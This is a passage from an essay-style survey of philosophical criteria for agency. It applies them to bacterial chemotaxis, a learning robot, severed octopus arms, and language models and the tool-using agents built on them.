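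Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things. Their full definition requires a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would tend to run down in isolation. The network must also alter its interaction with the environment in ways that help maintain some of those processes. Habits or patterns of brain activity could in principle form such a network. Under this definition, an agent's boundary is not always where one expects it. A spider maintains its web and the web helps to feed the spider, so the web seems to count as part of the spider. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open whether surroundings that regularly depend on an agent should be included in it.

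### A bacterium swimming towards food

Their clearest case of agency is chemotaxis, movement guided by chemicals. A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* swims by rotating its flagella, the long filaments on its surface. It swims roughly straight until some of the flagella reverse, which makes it tumble, and then sets off in a new, more or less random direction. When the concentration of food is rising, it tends to swim for longer before it tumbles.

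An example with invented numbers shows how a bacterium can move up a gradient without choosing its direction. Suppose it swims at 20 micrometres a second, can go only up or down the gradient, and is equally likely to go either way after a tumble. If runs up the gradient last two seconds on average and runs down last one, an average pair of runs takes it 40 micrometres up and 20 down. It gains 20 micrometres every three seconds, about a third of its swimming speed.

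The bacterium doesn't need a map for this. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it receives only a signal that gets stronger or weaker, and that only the observer sees the gradient in space. All three conditions seem to hold. The cell produces itself, it changes the rotation of its own flagella, and the food it reaches keeps its metabolism going.

Barandiaran and colleagues limit their example to chemotaxis that depends on metabolism, because bacteria also swim towards some chemicals that resemble food but that they cannot digest. The sensing mechanism then works as usual but does not benefit the cell. They hold that a subsystem regulating by a fixed norm, whatever the state of the rest of the organism, acts on the organism as an outside constraint. For this reason, they are unsure what to say about reflexes. Applied strictly, their principle implies that if two bacteria swam up identical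 gradients in identical ways, but metabolism guided only one of them, only that one would be acting. An observer with a video camera, of the kind Floridi used for his table, could not tell which one it was.

### A robot that passes one test and fails the other

The account is still functional, but it depends on what happens inside the system, whereas Floridi and Sanders require only suitable observables. The two sets of conditions are less similar than their wording suggests.

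Individuality has no counterpart in Floridi and Sanders's criteria, which let the observer choose the system's boundary. Interactivity requires only mutual influence, and Barandiaran and colleagues consider such coupling too weak for agency. Autonomy is closest to interactional asymmetry, but each can occur without the other. A pendulum has autonomy because it swings unprompted, but it lacks interactional asymmetry because it does not alter the conditions under which it meets the air. A bird that tilts a wing only in response to gusts does alter those conditions, so its tilting shows asymmetry without autonomy.

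Adaptability, as Floridi and Sanders define it, differs from what Barandiaran and colleagues call adaptive modulation. For Floridi and Sanders, a system adapts when its interactions change its transition rule, even if the change leaves it worse off. A gambler who learns to double his stake after every loss has adapted in this sense. For Barandiaran and colleagues, modulation is adaptive when it helps to maintain the system, even if the rule governing it never changes.

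Barandiaran and colleagues ask whether a Khepera, a small wheeled research robot, is an agent just because it can move around an arena. Suppose the robot moves without being prompted, senses walls, bumps into movable blocks, and revises its steering rule after each collision to improve a score that its programmers chose. It is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at the level of what it senses and how it moves, so Floridi and Sanders would call it an agent. It also modulates its interaction with the arena, at least in the loose sense. But its wheels and circuits do not make or repair one another, and it changes little if left unused for a month. The score is the programmers' norm, and hitting every wall has no consequences for the robot.

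The verdicts below apply both sets of conditions to this robot and to some earlier cases.

| System | Interactive, autonomous and adaptable? | Individual, active source, with its own norms? |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Yes | Yes |
| Robot that learns to avoid walls | Yes | No: its boundary and its norm come from people |
| MENACE in ordinary use | No: hardly autonomous | No: its boundary and its norm come from people |
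| Protocell that pumps ions by a fixed rule | No: not adaptable | Yes |
| Bacterium in chemotaxis | Depends on the level | Yes, if its metabolism guides it |

Whether a bacterium counts as adaptive depends on the level at which it is observed, as its switch from digesting glucose to digesting lactose shows. Under some conditions, the cell's machinery for this switch can settle into either of two stable states, depending on which it was in before. Two cells may then respond differently to the same lactose because of what each was exposed to earlier. The proteins inside the cells have the same role as MENACE's beads, so whether the cells count as adaptive depends on whether the observer records those proteins.

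The robot becomes harder to classify if it also drives to a charging point whenever its battery runs low. The motors then depend on the battery, the battery depends on the motors to reach the charger, and the steering program depends on the battery and directs the motors. Each process would run down without the others, and the trip to the charger keeps them all going. Read literally, the 2009 definition seems to admit this robot, because it refers to processes and does not require them to build the parts in which they occur. The stricter requirement that parts produce one another is therefore a better basis for excluding the robot, since charging does not repair a worn gear. However, this requirement also makes it harder to admit the self-sustaining habits for which Barandiaran and colleagues wanted to leave room.

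### Whether natural selection already explains it

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) dispute the assumption behind all this, that a bacterium's goals need an account of agency. Bacteria that swam towards food left more descendants than those that did not, so the mechanism spread. Natural selection explains why the behaviour suits the bacterium's needs, and the chemistry of its receptors and flagella explains how it works. Human beings can also set themselves arbitrary goals, such as winning a game, but that takes a complex nervous system. DiFrisco and Gawne see nothing else common to yeast, ferns and mammals that would need a third notion of goal-directedness to explain it.

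They also doubt that anyone can test claims about an organism's own goals. If a stem cell dies without specialising, its behaviour fits either specialising or dying as its goal. Saying that a wound heals because the organism aims to heal it does not predict when healing will fail, whereas knowledge of the signalling molecules might. Experimenters also cannot check that "the whole organism" caused something, because they cannot disturb the whole without disturbing its parts. The critics therefore call biological agency a concept without a research programme.

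DiFrisco and Gawne mainly criticise a group of biologists and philosophers, among them Sonia Sultan, who present agency as a way to fill gaps in gene-centred explanation. Sultan replies, in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), that her view involves nothing beyond physical processes and attributes no conscious desires to organisms. DiFrisco and Gawne treat the organisational school separately and more gently. They think it defines agency through features of cells that biologists can explain without the word "agency", so the word isn't needed there.

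Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, argues that DiFrisco and Gawne mistake agency, a phenomenon to be explained, for a rival explanation. Selection gave organisms their goals, as it gave them eyes, but explaining vision also requires optics. We cannot predict whether a particular fox will give up a chase, or which way the hare will turn, just from knowing that foxes evolved to chase hares. Ball wants a theory of agency to explain how organisms make such decisions, and he expects the explanation to be mechanistic. His argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks selection is the whole explanation, but DiFrisco and Gawne also want mechanisms. They and Ball still disagree about whether a general concept of agency would help find them.

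Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, offers a more specific way to test claims about goals. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns whichever way the gazelle turns. One can vary the circumstances while keeping the presumed goal fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes as the goal requires. This would not distinguish every pair of possible goals, but it does rule some out. Fulda thinks the organisational school successfully locates agency among physical causes but has trouble showing that goals explain anything the causes do not, which is close to DiFrisco and Gawne's complaint. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, argue more modestly that talk of goals can be briefer and less computationally demanding than a step-by-step account, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works.

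The organisational school's best defence is that selection explains how a trait became common, while closure explains what keeps an organism going now. But selection can favour a trait that shortens the organism's life. Males of *Antechinus*, a genus of small marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they suffer anaemia and internal bleeding and die soon afterwards, while males that experimenters keep from mating live longer. DiFrisco and Gawne can explain this easily, because selection depends on offspring. If an animal's norm is to maintain itself, the mating looks like a failure. Autonomy theorists could reply that the self-maintaining organisation extends across generations, but then the individual male's survival no longer sets the norm.

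A protocell assembled from scratch in a laboratory would have no ancestors, so selection could not have given it any goals. If it made its own membrane and pumped out ions that could burst it, then under the organisational account the pumping would be its own action from the first day. DiFrisco and Gawne would presumably say that the chemistry explains the pumping completely. Both sides could be right about the chemistry, and it is hard to name an experiment on the protocell for which they would predict different results.

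## The octopus arm, a part that meets the criteria

Unlike most parts of an animal, an octopus arm does enough by itself to raise the question of whether it is an agent. It contains a large share of the animal's nerve cells and keeps gripping things after someone has cut it off. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca uses the arm as a counterexample to Floridi and Sanders. He argues that it meets all three of their criteria for agency but isn't an agent, because we can make sense of what it does only as part of what the octopus does. He thinks the same is true of existing AI systems.

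### What an arm does without the brain

Carls-Diamante (2022), in *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, puts 350 million neurons in the eight arms, 120 to 180 million in the optic lobes, which process vision, and 45 to 50 million in the central brain. Each arm therefore has about 44 million, nearly as many as the central brain. Figà-Talamanca puts the arms' share of all these neurons at three fifths, which matches the higher counts for the other parts. The lower counts give slightly more than two thirds. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the central brain, the optic lobes and the arms.

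Fraser Rowell's classic experiments on severed arms, reported in *Excitatory and Inhibitory Pathways in the Arm of Octopus* (1963), traced the reflexes of single suckers to clusters of nerve cells within the arm. According to Carls-Diamante, the suckers still grasped when touched up to three hours after amputation. An arm pricked with a needle pulled away and bent so that its suckers were likely to meet the needle. *Designing Brains for Pain* describes other isolated arms that accepted a sardine but rejected one soaked in bitter quinine.

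The arm also determines some details of movement that one might expect the brain to calculate. To bring food to its mouth, an octopus stiffens its boneless arm into segments with joints between them, rather like a human arm. Sumbre, Fiorito and colleagues (2006), in *Octopuses Use a Human-like Strategy to Control Precise Point-to-Point Arm Movements*, found that two waves of muscle activation travel towards each other along the arm, and that the middle joint forms where they collide. If one wave starts at the base and the other at the food, and both travel at the same speed, they meet halfway, so the two segments are equal in length without anything having to measure them.

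Figà-Talamanca credits this finding to *Octopus arm movements under constrained conditions* (Richter, Hochner and Kuba, 2015), which reports a different experiment. Richter and colleagues placed six octopuses, one at a time, in a transparent box with a hole just wide enough for a single arm. The animals pulled food in through the hole, and outside the box their arms never formed the complete set of joints. The paper also cites earlier evidence from brain damage that suggests higher brain areas are needed to plan and carry out fetching. So the arm sets the position of the joint, but it probably doesn't fetch by itself, though Figà-Talamanca assumes for the sake of his argument that it does. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* similarly suggests that the brain chooses the behaviour and circuits in the arm work out the details.

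### Whether the arm meets all three criteria

The arm is clearly interactive. It responds differently to different things it touches, and it moves them.

Figà-Talamanca bases the arm's autonomy mainly on its independence from the brain, but Floridi and Sanders require a change of state without a stimulus. The arms in Rowell's experiments responded to touches and pinpricks. *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion* reports that amputated arms can also make the normal reaching movement after experimenters apply a short burst of electrical pulses to the nerve cord. In both cases the arm acted without the brain but in response to a stimulus, so these experiments don't show that it meets Floridi and Sanders's condition. While the arm is attached, a command from the brain is itself a stimulus to it.

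An octopus arm shows some autonomy when it completes a reach that has already started, much as Alan cleared a row of matchboxes after hearing that the machine had lost. Some octopuses also shed an arm to distract a predator, and according to Lab News' *Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?* the shed arm keeps moving for a long time. This movement comes closer to the autonomy Floridi and Sanders require, though the wound and the surrounding water may both be stimulating the arm.

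Adaptability is the most doubtful of the three criteria. Figà-Talamanca says the arm most likely acquired its stored patterns of movement through experience, but the experiment he cites, by Richter and colleagues, found no clear learning. Its six octopuses reached for a target in two ways. Straight reaches succeeded 87% of the time on average and took 2.4 seconds, while waving movements succeeded 28% of the time and took 12.4 seconds. An animal that learned from its results should have come to prefer the straight reach. Only one octopus used it significantly more in the last third of the experiment than in the first, and another used it less. Richter and colleagues concluded that the octopuses were choosing among movements they already had, though they allow that the animals may not have been motivated enough to learn.

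Octopuses learn in other experiments, but it isn't clear that their arms do. Tamar Gutnick and her colleagues trained octopuses to push an arm down one branch of a Y-shaped tube. Both branches contained food, but a net blocked it in the wrong one. IFLScience's *Octopus arms don't have a mind of their own* reports that five of the six animals learned the right direction and could then find the food with arms they had not used before. If the rule had been stored only in the trained arm, the other arms would have had to learn it separately.

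Someone who watched one arm without knowing the brain's commands would see it turn left on Monday and right on Friday in the same tube, and would conclude that its transition rule had changed. An observer who also recorded the commands might find that the arm followed the same rule on both days but received different input. Similarly, MENACE's rule no longer appeared to change once we counted the beads, but the beads were inside the machine. Here, whatever changed seems to lie mostly outside the arm, so the adaptation belongs to the octopus.

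Two reports suggest that arms might change their own rules. Carls-Diamante reports a proposal that an arm's nervous system stores information about its activity for minutes, possibly up to an hour, and that the animal can use this information in learning. *Arm injury produces long-term behavioral and neural hypersensitivity in octopus* (2014) found that an injury leaves neurons more excitable for at least 24 hours. If the same touch then produces a stronger response, an observer who tracks only touches and movements will see a change of rule, while one who also measures excitability will see a change of state. But neurons in uninjured arms became more excitable too, so the injured arm does not seem to have learned this on its own.

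One could test whether the arm is adaptable by training only one arm of an octopus, removing that arm and an untrained one, and comparing their responses to the same touch. If the responses differed in a way that reflected the training, the trained arm would have retained a learned rule of its own. Without such a result, the arm is interactive, modestly autonomous, and only possibly adaptable.

### Whether a part can be an agent

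Figà-Talamanca's argument can still work, because we can imagine an arm that does learn. Suppose that after touching a few sardines soaked in quinine, the arm rejected all sardines, even after being severed. It would then meet all three criteria, though with some doubt about autonomy, and we would still have to decide whether it was an agent.

Figà-Talamanca imagines a severed arm that grips food and bends exactly as it would in fetching. We call the movement fetching when the arm is attached because it brings food to the mouth, but without a mouth, the arm might equally be inspecting the food or just twitching. We cannot tell what the arm is doing without considering the rest of the octopus, so he concludes that we cannot properly call the arm an agent.

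Another finding, which he doesn't use, supports him. The Scientist's *How the Octopus Keeps Its Arms Straight* reports that severed arms grasp most things they touch but never octopus skin. This makes sense in an animal whose eight arms could otherwise grab one another, but it serves no purpose for a severed arm.

However, the behaviour of undoubted agents also depends on context. A woman signing her name may be buying a house or giving an autograph, and we can't tell which from the movement of her hand. Figà-Talamanca considers a similar objection about sailors, whose separate tasks make full sense only as parts of navigating a ship. He replies that we can still describe each sailor as steering or calculating when we look at the sailor alone, whereas a compass's behaviour has a purpose only in relation to its user.

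On this reply, a part of a larger undertaking can be an agent, so the arm must fail to be one for some other reason. Figà-Talamanca's reason is that it lacks functional unity, the ability both to generate one's own goals and to pursue them. The arm pursues goals it did not generate. The octopus's brain arguably generates goals but cannot pursue them without a body, so he counts only the whole octopus as an agent.

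Functional unity is a further condition on agency, close to Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement that an agent have its own norms. Floridi and Sanders deliberately left such conditions out. The octopus arm gives them a reason to add one only if they already agree that the arm isn't an agent. They could instead say that the arm is an agent at a level of abstraction that includes what one arm touches and how it moves, and that the octopus is an agent at a level that includes where the animal goes, what it hunts and where it hides. Floridi already says something like this about a company and its employees, and Franklin and Graesser said it about Sumpy and its parts.

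Figà-Talamanca also considers the defence that the criteria were meant only for artificial agents, which would make the octopus arm irrelevant. He answers that a special kind of agency that needs an exception wherever it differs from the ordinary kind should have another name. Floridi and Sanders could hardly use this defence, because Floridi arrives at the criteria by asking what makes Alice an agent.

 

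Floridi and Sanders can therefore consistently call a learning arm an agent, but anyone who thinks an arm is too simple to be an agent will want a stricter definition.

### Where the agent ends

The reply from levels is incomplete because a level of abstraction only lists what an observer records. To apply the criteria, the observer must also sort those observables into the system and its surroundings. A command from the brain is an input if the system is the arm, but an internal transition if the system is the whole octopus. The same movement therefore counts as prompted in the first case and unprompted in the second, and the three criteria do not determine which division to use.

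Besides the arm and the whole octopus, we could consider a single sucker with its cluster of nerve cells, all eight arms with the ring of fibres that joins them but without the brain, or the octopus together with a jar it is opening. Any of these would be an agent at some level if it responded, changed unprompted and revised its rules.

The small number of fibres linking the brain with the arms does not by itself justify drawing a boundary there, because the same rule would also separate off the optic lobes, and a few fibres can carry a command that determines what the whole arm does. Cutting the fibres also changes the arm's behaviour. Carls-Diamante reports that severed arms grasped more strongly than the arms of intact animals usually did, so the brain seems normally to restrain the grip. Under Barandiaran and colleagues' condition of individuality, the agent would be the octopus rather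 than the arm, because an arm cannot keep itself alive.

### AI systems as scaffolds

Figà-Talamanca draws the same conclusion about AI systems as about arms. When software in a self-driving car changes the route to avoid an obstacle, he says, it processes information about routes, but the person who chose the destination does the driving. This argument is unconvincing as it stands, because a taxi passenger also chooses the destination but does not drive the taxi. His case is stronger for a recommender system, which selects posts or products for people to see, because it is hard to describe what the system does without mentioning those people.

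He proposes calling AI systems "responsive and contested scaffolds" instead of agents. In the philosophy of mind, a scaffold is a part of someone's surroundings that supports thinking, feeling or deciding, such as pen and paper used for long multiplication. AI systems are responsive because they take in relevant information and change their behaviour without further instructions from the user. They are contested partly because users and even designers have limited understanding and control of them, which makes it unclear who or what originated an action. It may also be unclear whose purposes they serve. For example, a recommender system finds posts for a user while gathering information about that user for the company to use or sell.

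The octopus comparison fits this proposal imperfectly. An arm is part of the octopus, whereas a scaffold is part of an agent's surroundings, so it matters whether the car's software is part of a larger agent or something an agent uses. An arm also feeds only one animal, but the user and the company may want different things from a recommender system, and calling the system a part does not settle which of them it is part of. Figà-Talamanca acknowledges this difficulty with the word "contested" but does not resolve it.

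Showing that an AI system is more than a scaffold would require showing that it has functional unity. Figà-Talamanca thinks this is possible in theory, and suggests that several AI systems might also form such a unity together, in which case the group, not its members, would be the agent. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) likewise denies that current systems are genuine agents, partly because they work within objectives that people have programmed into them.

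Where a goal came from cannot be the whole test, since evolution gave the octopus its appetite. It is more useful to ask what happens to the goal when the people around the system are gone. Suppose a company that runs delivery robots goes bankrupt and the orders stop. A robot that keeps driving its last route with nothing to deliver is like the severed arm. Recharging itself would not prove much either. Figà-Talamanca discusses a self-driving car whose software reroutes it to a filling station when fuel runs low, and replies that the software preserves the car and keeps itself working only insofar as it does so. But if the robot took up some new pursuit, gave it up when it went badly and found the means for another, we could describe what it was doing without mentioning the company or its customers. We would still need to check that nobody had programmed it to do this when orders ran out.

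## Language models and the software agents built on them

The name of a language model can refer to several systems. Someone who asks whether ChatGPT is an agent may mean the model's weights stored on a server, a conversation with one user, a program that works through a task overnight, or OpenAI's whole process of replacing one version with the next. The three criteria give different results for each system, and some of the disagreement about whether language models are agents comes from using evidence about one system to judge another.

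### The network by itself

A large language model is a network that takes in text and assigns each word or word-piece in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its weights are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) explains how training sets the weights, which start at random values. The network receives the beginning of a sentence, such as "Elephants don't play", and an untrained one may well give "purple" a higher probability than "chess", the word that follows in the training text. An algorithm measures the error, works backwards through the network to find how each weight contributed to it, and adjusts each one slightly. After a vast number of such steps, developers train the network further on particular tasks and on people's ratings of its answers. The weights then stay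 fixed until the next round of training.

The trained network's stimulus is the incoming text. The same text will produce the same probabilities tomorrow, because processing it today doesn't change the network. Nothing in the network changes without input, and its rules stay the same. If only the weights count as its state, it has only one state, and every agent needs two. The network is closest to the mill in Floridi's table.

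### One conversation

A chatbot needs a program around the network. The program picks the next word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. It repeats this until it picks a marker that ends the reply. The text so far is called the context, and it is the state of the conversation. If the context is *c* and the program picks the word *w*, the next state is *c* followed by *w*.

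Barandiaran and Almendros suggest an experiment that shows how little a chatbot keeps beyond the text of the conversation. A user asks it to think of a number and keep it secret. The chatbot may reply that it has one, but unless the program lets it write private notes, it has nowhere to store the number. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on photographs and written instructions to himself.

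The stimulus is now the user's message. Once it arrives, the program may add a thousand words with no further input, so an observer who records each word sees the conversation change state unprompted for a minute or so. MENACE had the same slight autonomy while Alan cleared its boxes. If the observer records only whole messages and replies, the conversation never changes state unprompted.

Adaptability is harder to judge, because language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the context while their weights stay the same. Suppose a user makes up two words and asks whether a robin is a "dax" or a "blick". The model can only guess. If the user then says that sparrows and gulls are daxes and that trout and eels are blicks, and asks again, the model answers "dax". The examples have changed how the model answers the same question, so at a level that records questions and answers, interaction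 has changed the transition rule. If the whole context counts as part of the state, the rule is the same throughout, just as MENACE's was once we counted the beads. Unlike MENACE, the model can also apply what it learned to a case that was not among the examples.

For MENACE, it made sense to count only changes that last from one game to the next. Someone who plays forty games of noughts and crosses against a chatbot in a single conversation might find that a trick that won the first few games stops working. She would have good reason to call her opponent adaptable. But if she opened a new conversation the next morning, the trick would work again. MENACE stored what it learned in its beads, separately from the board, whereas the chatbot's context held both the position on the board and whatever the chatbot had learned about her, and both were lost when the conversation closed. Because of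 this learning in context, the conversation passes the test of adaptability, but the network does not.

### An agent that keeps notes

Developers add features to chatbots to make what they call agents. Barandiaran and Almendros describe five kinds: memory stored outside the context, instructions to write a plan before acting, instructions to check and correct earlier output, tools such as a web browser or a programming console, and exchanges with other models. A controlling program calls the network, carries out any command in its reply, adds the result to the context and calls the network again, without needing a person to type anything in between.

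Suppose a shop asks such an agent to find out why its website loses orders. The agent reads the code, runs tests, and after three hours discovers that the payment tests fail unless the database has just been restarted. It fixes the fault and saves a note about the database. When the shop reports another fault a week later, the agent reads its note and restarts the database before doing anything else.

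The shop's request is a stimulus, and so is each test result if the shop's computers are outside the boundary. Between results, the agent revises its plan and starts new tests, long after the last message from a person. If a timer starts the agent every morning, the agent starts itself only if we count the timer as part of it. Its rule has also changed, since what happened last week now leads it to take a different first step when it gets a similar request about the same website. If someone deletes the note and repeats the request, and the agent goes back to running the tests first, then the note carried the new rule. A shop employee who edited the note would also change the rule, much as Alan could have done by adding beads.

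At the level of requests, commands and results, this agent is interactive, autonomous in Floridi and Sanders's sense, and adaptable, although its network's weights have not changed.

### Deployment and retraining

The largest of the four systems includes the process that changes the weights. A company releases a model, collects conversations and ratings, trains new weights partly on them and releases the result. Retraining changes the network's own rule, because the same text now leads to different probabilities.

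The stimuli are the users' messages and ratings. Whether the system changes without a stimulus depends on whether we count the company's staff as part of it. The staff start training runs without any user asking, so a system that includes them is autonomous. If we exclude them, retraining is a change made to the model from outside. Alan could be counted as part of MENACE without trouble because he had no influence over its moves, but the people who retrain a language model choose the data, the measure of error and the release date. A system that includes them easily meets the criteria for agency, but that system is a large part of a company.

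| System | Stimulus | What changes unprompted | Which rule changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with fixed weights | Incoming text | Nothing | None |
| One conversation | The user's messages | The context, until the reply ends | How it answers, until the conversation closes |
| Agent with stored notes | Requests and tool results | Plans and next steps, for hours | How it goes about a task, as long as the notes last |
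| Deployment and retraining | Messages and ratings | Training and release, if the staff are inside the boundary | The network's own probabilities |

### Agency without intelligence

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) calls ChatGPT a new form of agency. He argues that language models do not think, reason or understand, because they work on the form of texts and not on their meaning. His evidence includes a model's failure to answer "Laura" when asked for the name of Laura's mother's only daughter. Yet the models often succeed at tasks for which people need intelligence. Floridi concludes that we have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent.

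This fits the criteria he co-authored, which leave out mental states. He also argues that a model is more of an agent than a sea wave because a wave changes the shore but cannot learn to do so better. He says ChatGPT improved greatly on GPT-3 because its developers used reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its outputs. Most of its errors, he adds, soon disappear because the models keep learning.

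Both kinds of learning happen during training, so they belong to the cycle of deployment and retraining. The chatbot a user talked to in March 2023 had fixed weights and learned only within its context. Floridi's argument is therefore stronger for the whole cycle than for the chatbot that answered the question about Laura, although learning in context would support a weaker version of it.

Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, combine systems in a similar way. They merge Floridi and Sanders's criteria with those of *Defining Agency* into four conditions (interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity), and they argue that AI based on large models meets all four more fully than earlier kinds of AI. Their evidence for autonomy is that the models produce output without step-by-step guidance, which they do within a conversation, but their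 evidence for adaptability includes continuous training, which happens outside the conversation. They also weaken the normativity condition by accepting goals that users set.

In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, Maud van Lier disagrees with both halves of Floridi's phrase. She denies that the models are free of intelligence and doubts that they are agents. She proposes a narrower meaning of "agent", on which an agent can act autonomously and things can be "up to" it. On that meaning, the shop's agent would not qualify just by restarting the database unprompted. Whether to restart it would also have to be up to the agent, and the three criteria provide no way to determine that.

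### If its actions had different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) count a system as an agent, roughly, if it would follow a different policy were its actions to affect the world differently. If *e* is the way in which actions affect the world, and π(*e*) is the policy the system would then follow, the system is an agent if π(*e*′) ≠ π(*e*) for some other *e*′. A thermostat fails this test because, if it were wired so that its signal for heat cooled the room, it would keep sending that signal as the room got colder.

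Suppose a command called "archive", which used to put files into storage, starts deleting them. The four systems differ in whether they would detect the change.

1. The network by itself gives the same probabilities for the same text. With its weights fixed and nothing in the text about the change, it goes on favouring the command.
2. In a conversation, the model can stop recommending the command if the user mentions that it now deletes files.
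3. A tool-using agent can find out for itself. It archives a file, sees that the file is gone, restores it from a backup and makes a note to copy files instead.
4. If the company trains a new model on records of such accidents, the new weights may favour copying from the start.

The result depends on how long we wait and what the system can observe. A thermostat also passes after a long enough wait if we count the electrician who rewires it as part of the system.

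This test is stricter than Floridi and Sanders's adaptability criterion in one respect. A company could retrain its model on randomly generated ratings. The interactions would change the model's rule, so the model would be adaptable in their sense, but its new policy would have no connection to what its actions bring about, because the ratings would have been the same even if "archive" had worked differently.

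Kenton and colleagues turned their definition into an algorithm for finding agents from data, using a causal model with two kinds of variable. In the example, ordinary variables record which command the system gives and what happens to the file. Mechanism variables describe how the ordinary variables get their values, such as what "archive" does and which policy picks the command. Roughly, the algorithm looks for a policy that changes when the effects of actions change.

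*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that nothing in the method determines which variables are mechanisms. One could list the behaviour of "archive" as an ordinary variable, like a setting that the system reads before it acts. The causal facts would be the same, but the algorithm finds an agent in a model with mechanism variables and none in the equivalent model without them. The same problem arose with MENACE's beads and with the parameter that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde could not always distinguish from a variable. The paper also points out that someone must specify which variables represent what an agent wants, and that the algorithm is theoretical and cannot be run on a real system. The test is still useful as an informal question, because one can rewire a thermostat or change what a command does.

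In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) define a system as having functional agency if it generates actions towards an objective using information from its environment, can represent how actions relate to outcomes, and can adapt its behaviour to maintain or improve its performance when that relation changes. They exclude an ordinary thermostat because it fails the last two conditions, whereas Franklin and Graesser reluctantly count it as an agent.

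Each condition comes in levels, and a system can be at a high level on one and a low level on another.

| Condition | Levels, lowest first | Language model | Human being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating actions | Reactive: from the current observation. Stateful: from a running summary of the situation. Epistemic: from flexible knowledge and beliefs | Stateful | Epistemic |
| Modelling outcomes | Association: what goes with what. Intervention: what an action will do. Counterfactual: what another action would have done | Association | Counterfactual |
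| Adapting | Contextual: behaviour shifts with the context. Parametric: the policy itself is updated. Reflective: the system reasons about how to update it | Contextual | Reflective |

The entries for the language model fit a conversation. An agent that changes one setting, runs a test and observes the result is collecting evidence about interventions, and repeated retraining adapts the model by changing its parameters. Miehling and colleagues expected tools and interaction to raise a whole system to a higher level than the model inside it. They also wrote that language models of the time could mimic causal reasoning in familiar settings but did not actually reason causally. An agent's success with the website would not by itself refute this, since its training data might contain thousands of similar faults. A better test would use a made-up machine with controls that work in ways no training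 text describes.

### Whether the goals are its own

A system has functional agency, or autonomy in means, if it works out how to reach an objective, even one that somebody else supplied. Barandiaran and Almendros think that a system with only this kind of autonomy is an automaton.

They consider Floridi's idea of agency too liberal, because not everything a system puts out is an action. Someone who reaches for a bicycle acts, but someone blown against it by the wind does not. They distinguish between an operation, which has a purpose only for whoever designed or uses the machine, and an action, which has a purpose for whoever performs it. Translating a letter is an operation when a machine does it and an action when a person does. They suggest the neutral word "task" for something that either can perform. They also reverse Floridi's phrase and describe a language model as collective intelligence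 without agency, or a library that talks, because it draws on an enormous amount of human writing.

Xabier Barandiaran co-wrote *Defining Agency*, and the 2024 paper applies that work's three conditions to language models. A language model fails individuality because people, not its own activity, build and maintain it. It is also unclear what the individual would be, since the candidates include the text being processed, the weights, and hardware that works the same way whatever program it runs. The model fails normativity because nothing is at stake for it. Its developers supplied the measure of error that shaped it, and it does not react when it makes a mistake, although it can often find the mistake when asked. The paper's verdict on interactional asymmetry is less severe. A model responds to prompts, but it also takes its own output as input, and with the right additions it can partly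 set the conditions for what it does next.

Separating the four systems partly answers the point about individuality, because we can then say which one we mean, but it does not give us an individual that maintains itself. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that norms may come from habits that sustain one another, as well as from metabolism. Suppose the shop's agent automatically loses any note it has not used for a month, and that its notes often lead it to consult other notes. Some sets of notes would then survive only because the agent kept acting on them, which is a little like a habit. But the programmers chose the one-month limit, and the agent would run just as well if all the notes disappeared and it had to start again, so it is hard to see what would count as going badly for the agent.

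They think the models matter more for their effect on human agency. A writer whose software completes her sentences may see the words she was about to type appear on the screen, and accept them as her own. They call this "midtended" agency, because the software intervenes while she is still forming an intention and not just when she carries it out. Midtended agency resembles the scaffold in Figà-Talamanca's proposal, but with a scaffold we can usually tell which part of the work is the writer's.

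Formosa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 with a different argument. They base their account of what they call basic agency on Floridi and Sanders's criteria, and add that an agent must pursue goals it has defined for itself. They deny that current AI has basic agency, mainly because it optimises objectives that people specified in advance. But they think a bacterium has basic agency, and it didn't choose its need for sugar either. To distinguish the two cases, they must also claim that the bacterium's goal is its own because it has to reach that goal to survive. They do appeal to self-maintenance, which supports their conclusion better than the point about who specified the objectives.

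They place autonomous agency above basic agency, using "autonomous" in the moral philosopher's sense of governing oneself. Autonomy comes in degrees. A remote-controlled car has none, while a self-driving car has what they call machine autonomy because it follows a complex algorithm without a person at the controls. Full autonomy requires setting and ranking one's own goals, choosing from a worthwhile range of options, and being able to examine and revise one's values. They borrow from Joseph Raz the example of a man trapped in a pit, who can choose when to drink his drop of water but does not direct his life. They compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because both have values that others imposed and that they cannot examine critically. The third kind, moral agency, concerns whether a system's behaviour can and should answer to moral requirements.

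### A profile in place of a verdict

Leonard Dung doubts that one yes-or-no answer is useful. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system by its position on five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, the tendency to seek certain states in many situations and to maintain them against disturbance;
- autonomy, which begins with starting one's own behaviour and increases with reliance on learning;
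- efficacy, the ability to affect the world without somebody else's help;
- planning, the ability to make decisions that depend on one another over a long period;
- intentionality, the ability to act for reasons, which in its full form includes reflecting on them.

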